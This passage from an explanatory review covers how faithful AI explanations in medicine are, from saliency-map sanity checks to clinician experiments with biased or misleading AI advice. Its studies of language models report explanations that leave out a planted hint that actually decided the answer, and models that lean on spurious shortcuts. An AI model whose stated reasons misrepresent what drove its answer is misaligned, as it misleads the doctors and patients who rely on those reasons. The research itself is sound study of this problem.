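Attributions are also a poor guide to treatment. Fast breathing adds 9 points to the patient's predicted risk, but slowing it with a sedative might kill the patient, even though the predicted risk would fall. An attribution shows how the model's output depends on an input, not how changing that input would affect the patient's health.

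### A language model's written reasons

A language model can explain an answer in sentences, which are much easier to read than a coloured X-ray. It produces them as it does any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Reasons written before the answer, often called a chain of thought, can influence it because the model continues from the text it has already written, but reasons written afterwards cannot. Neither kind is a record of the calculation inside the network, so researchers have to test whether the stated reasons affected the answer.

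### Early tests of saliency maps

People used to judge saliency maps largely by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be misleading. They took networks that recognised everyday objects, digits or clothing and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a map that reflected that learning should have changed.

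Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map even after they had randomised every layer. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values were scrambled, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone looking at the map could easily have missed the change.

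The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but performed no better than chance on new ones, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a digit. A doctor could not tell from such a map that the network had learned nothing useful.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the 2018 test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, because it highlighted the right object. The task probably matters because a picture of a single object has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. Failing the 2018 test is therefore a reason to be cautious about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's maps are always uninformative.

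In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency-map methods with radiologists at locating 10 common findings on chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the methods as widely used, and Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven did worse than the radiologists.

This comparison does not measure whether a map is faithful to the model. DeGrave's Covid-19 networks relied partly on text markers and shoulders, so a faithful map would have highlighted those features and scored badly. A low score alone cannot distinguish a map that misrepresents the model from a model that uses the wrong evidence.

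### Whether a map can warn of an error

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can show which of a model's answers are wrong when it is used at a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network (the older standard design for images) and a vision transformer on NIH chest X-rays, then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about 12 findings, and at every site about half or more of its positive answers were wrong.

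For each positive answer, the researchers calculated a score for how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's weight, the score is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. They then calculated the chance that a correct positive would score higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did the same for the network's confidence. The table gives the convolutional network's results with Grad-CAM.

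| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive answers that were correct | 36% | 53% | 43% |
| Chance that confidence ranks a correct one higher | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Chance that the map ranks a correct one higher | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Effect of adding the map to an error detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The detector in the last row already used the network's confidence and whether the network gave a similar score to a mirror image of the X-ray. Adding the map improved the detector by no more than 0.011, even at the favourable end of the uncertainty range, and made it worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, after accounting for confidence, the network was slightly more often wrong when its map concentrated more on the chest. In Hanoi it was more often right, the reverse of the rule the detector had learned at the NIH.

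In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positives were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. LIME and SHAP, tested on up to 500 X-rays per site, did no better at distinguishing right from wrong answers across the hospitals.

Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomised-weights test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. They failed as a warning of errors because wrong answers, like correct ones, usually came from features inside the chest. On 520 findings from the benchmark Saporta's team had used, the map's brightest point fell on the finding 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

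Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of each map and did not show the maps to radiologists. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights a healthy part of the lung, which a measure of concentration on the whole chest would miss. The maps helped to detect missed findings in some cases, by 0.024 to 0.052, but only after the researchers refitted the detector with labelled X-rays from the new hospital. They thought a hospital should use such X-rays to adjust the model's thresholds instead. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at the NIH threshold, although it still ranked patients with an AUROC of 0.83.

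### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct test of faithfulness is to hide part of an image and see whether the answer changes. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested vision-language models this way. These models answer written questions about a picture, and developers often illustrate an answer with the model's "attention", the weight it places on each part of the image as it writes. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of the 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell.

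For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the patches that mattered most tended to get slightly less attention than the others, with correlations from −0.05 to −0.17. On a second collection of X-rays the correlations were about +0.06, so attention was almost useless for identifying what drove the answer in either case. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14. But it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the question, so its heat maps highlighted parts of an image that it barely used.

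Two older classifiers trained on chest X-rays did better. Their Grad-CAM maps matched the regions radiologists had outlined, and did so more closely than chance. One of the two also passed a test in which researchers revealed the image bit by bit, starting with the parts the map ranked highest. Its score averaged 0.690, compared with 0.666 when they revealed the parts in random order, so the map was only slightly informative.

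Covering patches can mislead. A grey square is unlike anything in a normal X-ray, so the answer may change because the image looks strange rather than because the hidden tissue mattered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends that researchers instead make transformers ignore the hidden patches. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fillings as well as grey squares, and none produced a positive correlation for MedGemma on the first collection.

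### Tests of written reasons

Researchers can test a model's written reasons in a similar way, by removing the facts it cites. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 questions from American medical licensing exams to six language models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Each model answered and named five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again.

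One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited both the cleft palate and the heart defect, but its answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect and not when they removed the cleft palate. In total, three of its five concepts affected the answer.

Across all six models the share was 23.3%, ranging from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for DeepSeek-R1. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but had only 8.8% of their cited concepts in common. A doctor who asks two models for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis for quite different stated reasons.

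The 23.3% may understate how many concepts the models used. If a patient has crushing chest pain, an abnormal ECG and raised troponin, removing any one of them still leaves good evidence of a heart attack, so the test would count all three as unused. This may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call a paradox, that removing a cited concept changed correct answers less often (21%) than wrong ones (40%). Easy questions may contain several clues, and models may answer hard ones less firmly. Random variation, on the other hand, may inflate the figure. OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer only 73% of the time when the researchers repeated an unchanged question, so some answers could have changed whatever they deleted.

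*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a second test that avoids part of this problem. The models answered 86% to 92% of 100 exam questions correctly. Blanking out the words behind a reasoning step changed the answer for only about 10% of steps. Redundant clues could again explain much of this low rate.

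In the second test, the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two almost never did. The researchers knew the hint had changed the answer because they had added it themselves, so an explanation that gave only medical reasons left out the decisive one. In a hospital, a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in the notes might act as a similar hint. The models in both studies are older than the current ones, and exam questions are tidier than patient records.

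*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers help to predict the models' behaviour. Even an incomplete explanation can help if the factors it names also affect the model's answers in other cases.

### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Explanation methods have a better record of revealing faults that a model repeats across many cases. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-back messages, but LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The high accuracy came from a quirk of this set of messages and would not have held on messages from other sources.

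Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens in Zech's X-rays and the text markers in DeGrave's. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a dataset in which a patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis. An explanation that listed the number as a leading reason would reveal the problem at once, while the predictions alone would look excellent.

These successes and Chapagai's negative result are compatible. A developer who keeps seeing a bright corner across hundreds of maps can alter the corner to test whether the model relies on it. A doctor sees one map for one patient, and if the model has mistaken a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumour, the map will highlight the lung, just as it would for a real tumour. The method must also be able to display the shortcut. LIME's patches cannot show that a model relied on the overall tint of a picture, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

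### Reading a model's internal features

More recently, researchers have tried to identify what a network represents internally. Each layer turns an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers, and each number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list in terms of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then name each feature, or have a language model name it, based on the images that activate it most strongly.

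In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied this method to large models trained on medical images. In the best case, ten features kept 87.8% of a model's performance on later tasks, and many features corresponded to concepts that a language model could describe. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found that features extracted from a chest X-ray model were more likely to stand for a single concept than the model's original numbers. A doctor could in principle check ten named features, but not millions of weights. However, a name based on a feature's strongest examples may not fit its weaker ones.

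*PSF-Med* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study why MedGemma sometimes changes its answer when a question is reworded. Companion work to the study by Sadanandan and Behzadan traced the problem to one internal feature and retrained the nearby layers, which made the answers more consistent. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the retrained model, its attention heat maps still did not match the parts of the X-ray that affected its answers.

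### Faithful explanations and useful ones

All these tests change a model or its input and measure the effect on the output or the explanation. They don't measure whether the explanation improves a doctor's decisions. An explanation might correctly attribute a sepsis alert mainly to a lactate order, which would tell the doctor who placed the order nothing new. A faithful list of several thousand small contributions would be too long to use on a ward.

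An unfaithful explanation can be convincing. A doctor who reads sound medical reasons for a wrong diagnosis, with no mention of the hint that produced it, has less cause to doubt the answer than if the model had given no reasons. Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from the public. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate and complete than the other two models' answers, but the lay people found all three models about equally trustworthy. This small exercise did not test whether the reasons were faithful, but it suggests that readers without medical training may trust weaker answers as much as better ones.

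To measure whether explanations are useful, researchers have to give clinicians the same cases with and without them, include some cases that the model gets wrong, and compare the clinicians' decisions with the correct ones. An explanation could do well in such a test without being faithful to what the model did. For example, its list of reasons might prompt a doctor to recheck a blood result that the model never used.

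## Experiments on doctors who are given explanations

Researchers measure the effect of an explanation by comparing clinicians who see a model's prediction and its explanation with clinicians who see only the prediction. If they instead compared the first group with clinicians who had no AI, they would not be able to separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the prediction.

Researchers also need to look separately at how doctors respond to right and wrong advice. An explanation that made doctors follow a model more often, whatever it advised, would raise their average accuracy if the model was usually right. But it would also make the model's errors more dangerous by increasing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it.

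### What an explanation adds to a prediction

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each of patients with sepsis. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a simple list of the inputs that had mattered most.

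The AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors without help prescribed for the same patients. The shift was 85 ml an hour when doctors also saw the explanation. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The explanation therefore had no measurable effect beyond that of the recommendation. The experiment could not show whether the AI improved the prescriptions, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

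Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have changed doctors' decisions as much as they were willing to change them. The explanation was also very basic, and several doctors commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Doctors rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average. Their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, so a stated preference for explanations, like that of Diprose's physicians, may be a poor guide to how doctors use them.

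*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician could estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Everyone judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model classed as similar, with heat maps marking the matching regions.

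| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate helped a great deal, but the further gain of 1.4 days with explanations could easily be due to chance. Practice could also have contributed, because all the participants saw the explanations last. The task was unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye. They therefore had good reason to rely on the model, and would have done better still if they had copied its estimates.

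Individual results varied widely around the average. With the explanations, errors fell for six of the ten participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for the other four, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and attitude to AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, so these participants, unlike the intensive care doctors, seemed to know whether the explanations had helped them.

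Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by how far a participant moved towards the model's estimate. If a sonographer first guesses 20 weeks, the model says 24 and the sonographer settles on 22.6, the "weight of advice" is 2.6 / 4, or 0.65. The average was 0.65 when participants saw only the estimate and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust in the model did not rise either, although participants became slightly more confident in their own answers. By the end, their average comfort with using machine learning for this task in practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

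Other experiments have produced similar results. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was too small to distinguish from chance.

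In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants used a model to screen for strep throat. Some saw how much each finding had contributed to the model's advice, some saw similar examples, and others saw only figures on the model's performance. The performance figures were as useful as the explanations. Each group detected about 60% of the infections, compared with 10% when participants used a standard scoring rule.

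### Wrong advice with a visible fault

Explanations might usually add little but still be valuable if they let doctors catch the occasional bad error. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

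Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
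| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heat maps reduced that loss by about 2.3 points. The uncertainty range for the heat maps' effect runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

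The maps made the models' biases easy to see. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one with the colour over the patient's bones, because the model was estimating age from bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another model treated overweight patients as likely to have heart failure, and that its maps highlighted body fat.

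This result is a stronger argument against heat maps than doubts about whether they match what the model did, because here the maps correctly exposed the fault and most of the harm remained. To benefit, a clinician had to know that the colour marked what the model had used, notice that it lay outside the lungs and conclude that the prediction was worthless. The experiment does not show which of these steps failed. A developer looking through hundreds of such maps would probably have spotted the fault, but each clinician saw only three.

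### Persuasive reasons and medical students

A language model's written reasons are equally fluent whether its answer is right or wrong. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how such reasons affected 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 patients, students divided 100 points among five possible drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Only half of the students saw reasons with the advice.

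When the advice was right, reasons raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points compared with advice alone. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and made the students more certain of their answers. The average effect was a gain of 3.3 points:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3

By the same calculation, if the two effects stayed constant, giving doctors reasons would help on average when the advice was right more than 44% of the time (4.9 / 11.2) and do harm when it was right less often. Most products are probably right much more often than that where their developers tested them. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, though they aren't in medicine, and a hospital that has not tested a model on its own patients does not know how often the model is wrong for them.

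Telling students that the AI was unsure did not protect them from wrong advice that came with reasons. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered performance by 3.1 points in the first format and 6.6 in the second. Khanna and colleagues think the reasons gave students false certainty despite the stated probabilities. Explained wrong advice caused the largest drop, 12.4 points, among the most capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves, whom the paper calls "humble experts".

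*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reported a more lopsided result. The researchers gave 111 students who had not yet started their main hospital placements 25 questions in the style of the American licensing exam. One group received no explanations, one received correct AI-written explanations, and one received plausible but misleading ones. Solan (2026) gives the scores in *Study*, an article for endocrinologists.

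| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of errors that matched the misleading answer | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Misleading explanations more than halved the students' scores, while correct ones made no clear difference. Both kinds raised confidence by about the same amount. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those given misleading explanations were equally confident either way.

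It is odd that correct explanations did not help. In the misleading group, 91% of answers were wrong and 70% of those matched the answer that the explanation promoted, so students chose that answer about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% without an explanation. An explanation that promoted the right answer as strongly should have raised scores far above 23%. The correct explanations may have indicated an answer less clearly, which would make the comparison unfair.

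The questions were also very hard for these students. If each had five options, 21% is barely better than guessing, and students who are guessing have little basis for rejecting bad advice. The trial by Teng and colleagues shows that confident misinformation misleads beginners, but it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of being told an answer, because no group received an AI's answer without reasons.

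### Lay people and primary care doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of experts and non-experts. It first appeared as a preprint, and Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI also made a prediction for each photograph and was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the AI's predictions alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

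| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures are changes from each group's accuracy without AI, which averaged 69.7%. Written explanations had the best overall result but did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. They would therefore give worse results overall than the bare prediction if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%, a higher threshold than for the Chinese students. Low-quality written explanations also persuaded people.

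In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. This task was much harder than the first. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them.

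Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors' expertise protected them from wrong advice. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The doctors started with an accuracy of only 11.5%, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their scores even if they had followed it every time. The lay people started at about 70%, so their scores could fall much more.

To allow for the difference in difficulty, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students and counted "deferential" participants, people who were never right when the AI was wrong. The share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors. But this measure doesn't separate following bad advice from not knowing the answer. A doctor with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time without any AI.

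The doctors gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points). Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point gap could be due to chance. Written explanations did appear to bring doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy than it had been without AI.

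### How far expertise protects

Other experiments gave mixed results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and students diagnosed ear infections from photographs. Wrong AI suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians. Nagendran and colleagues cite a dermatology experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice. In their own experiment with intensive care doctors, years of experience made little difference to how closely the doctors followed the AI.

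Skill at the particular task seems to matter more than a medical degree or seniority, because it makes a wrong answer easier to recognise. A family doctor, for example, may know little more than a student about rare skin diseases. But skill does not fully protect doctors. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were diagnosing common causes of respiratory failure, and biased models still lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points.

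The clinicians who best resist errors may also gain least from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of specialists who score sleep recordings, cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited from explanations and experts did not. A hospital that supplied explanations mainly to help junior staff would be giving them to the people most likely to be misled by a wrong one.

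Training may not solve this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice contained deliberate, serious errors for half of the trial. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those assigned the flawed advice scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. The flawed advice therefore did harm despite the course, but the trial can't show whether the course reduced that harm, because everyone had taken it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a notice warning medical students that the software can be wrong, and report in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* that it did not work.

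### A format that appeared to help radiologists

The best result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

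| | Brief answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed the AI when its diagnosis and reasons were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed the AI when its diagnosis and reasons were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than the radiologists without AI. It also beat the brief-answer group by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped doctors recognise the AI's errors.

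Their figures give little support to that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a brief answer (30.6%). If the reasoning had helped them spot errors, the first figure should have been lower. They also accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasons were faulty (94.0%) as when they were sound (90.8%), which suggests they were not checking the reasons very closely.

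Better advice explains part of the gain. GPT-4 was right on one more case in 20 when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a brief answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so that case could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain. The researchers also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage.

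The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. A separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning over the brief answer. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so a few unusually skilled ones could also have influenced the result. The experiment is reasonable evidence that doctors do well with a language model that reasons before answering, but much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning is what helps them.

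When the AI was wrong, radiologists did worst with the list of five, accepting its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. A list looks complete, so a doctor may choose among the five options without considering whether the right answer is missing. However, the cases the AI got wrong differed between formats, and some errors may have been more tempting than others.

Other studies have found benefits. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports better diagnoses with a system that gives explanations in terms dermatologists use. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that such explanations, which combined text with marked regions of the image, made dermatologists more confident and more trusting than ordinary AI did, though more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

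*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. The review found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of those, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when they found the explanation very reassuring or were short of time. The quality of this research is uneven, and the review of imaging methods that describes the neurosurgeons' test rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

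### Who answers first

Doctors who see an AI's answer before making their own diagnosis may look for evidence that fits it, whereas those who have already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's. Xu's team tested both orders. Some participants decided alone and then saw the AI's output, while others saw it from the start and later reconsidered their answer with the output hidden.

Seeing the AI first made people more deferential by the researchers' measure. The share of deferential lay people rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 percentage points, for those who saw written explanations. That is roughly four people, because the 153 doctors were divided among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each.

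According to the paper's abstract, showing the AI's output first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. Xu calls the effect "a form of automation bias" in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. But final accuracy across all cases was practically the same in both orders. A hospital that made doctors answer first might therefore avoid some of the AI's errors without raising overall accuracy.

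Spitzer's team cites contrary research, in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence. That influence is mostly useful when the model is very accurate, but if the model has never been tested on the hospital's patients, it is safer to ask doctors to answer first, even though they will benefit less from good advice.

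### Reasons that a doctor can check

An explanation can help a doctor find an error only if the doctor can check it against something else. The sleep study describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists saw either the features of the X-ray that had influenced the AI or typical examples of the disease. Those who saw the features were more accurate and more willing to accept the AI's advice. A radiologist can look for a named feature on the X-ray but learns little about the patient from a typical example.

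But many of the misleading explanations in Teng's trial used accurate statements to support a false conclusion, so a student who checked each statement would have found nothing wrong. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited warning signs that were only partly present. When the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation was that its two halves did not match, which was close enough to the truth to convince a lay person. To catch this kind of error, the reader has to know how much asymmetry is normal.

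Doctors may stop using a model altogether if its reasons look absurd. One of Nicolson's participants agreed with the model on 97% of images when it gave only an estimate. This participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at some of the estimates. Agreement fell to 69%, and the participant's average error grew by 4.4 days. The model was as accurate as before, so the unconvincing explanations had led this participant to disregard good advice. Another participant found that the explanations increased trust. That participant's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days.

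Disagreement does not always have this effect. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system called AICare with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. It plots a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and lets the doctor open the underlying measurements. When the system's reasoning conflicted with clinicians' intuition but had plausible evidence behind it, they often reconsidered the case instead of dismissing the tool. Doctors can check and dispute a reason that traces back to a patient's blood results more easily than a coloured patch on an image of a skull.

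Senior clinicians examined the data more actively than juniors and used AICare to challenge the model, while juniors used it to organise their own analysis. Overall, clinicians reported a lower mental workload and more confidence, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. This is a mixed result, since a doctor who feels sure is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

### What written cases leave out

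Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, which are written descriptions or stored images of patients. Vignettes let researchers give every doctor the same case and control when the AI is wrong, and deliberately giving doctors wrong advice would be unethical with real patients. But vignettes remove much of what doctors normally use to catch a mistake. The primary care doctors in the skin experiment saw a photograph without the patient's age or history, and could not touch the skin or ask how long the rash had been there. Intensive care doctors usually give some fluid, watch the blood pressure and adjust the dose, but Nagendran's participants had to choose once.

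The experiments' results could also be too optimistic because participants had no patients waiting and no alarms going off, and they knew that researchers were studying their decisions. A doctor with two minutes to spare may not read an explanation. Wrong answers also harmed nobody, and it is hard to know whether fear of harming a patient would make doctors check the AI more carefully or rely on it to protect themselves from blame.

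The error rates were also artificial. Half of the AI predictions shown to Jabbour's clinicians came from a biased model, and every explanation in Teng's misleading group was wrong. On a ward, a doctor might see a model give 50 good answers before its first dangerous one, and by then might have stopped checking. A doctor who learns how each case turned out might instead discover where the model is weak. Experiments with 6 to 65 cases and no follow-up can't show which happens.

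None of these experiments randomly assigned explanations to doctors who were treating real patients and then compared the patients' outcomes. A hospital could run such a trial fairly easily with a model it already uses by showing every doctor the prediction but only half of them the explanation.

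## The argument over requiring explanations

Post-hoc explanations often don't reflect how the model works, and doctors who see them seldom decide much better than doctors who see only the prediction. Some scholars conclude that hospitals should use models simple enough to understand. Others would ask for better tests instead of explanations. A third group argues that doctors owe patients reasons even when a model is accurate.

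### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models from the start for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. A post-hoc explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. One that agrees with the model on 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

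This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which approximate the model. It is weaker against SHAP, whose shares describe how a score depends on the inputs, because that description can be accurate even if it is incomplete. Rudin prefers to call many such results "summaries of predictions", because "explanation" implies more than they provide.

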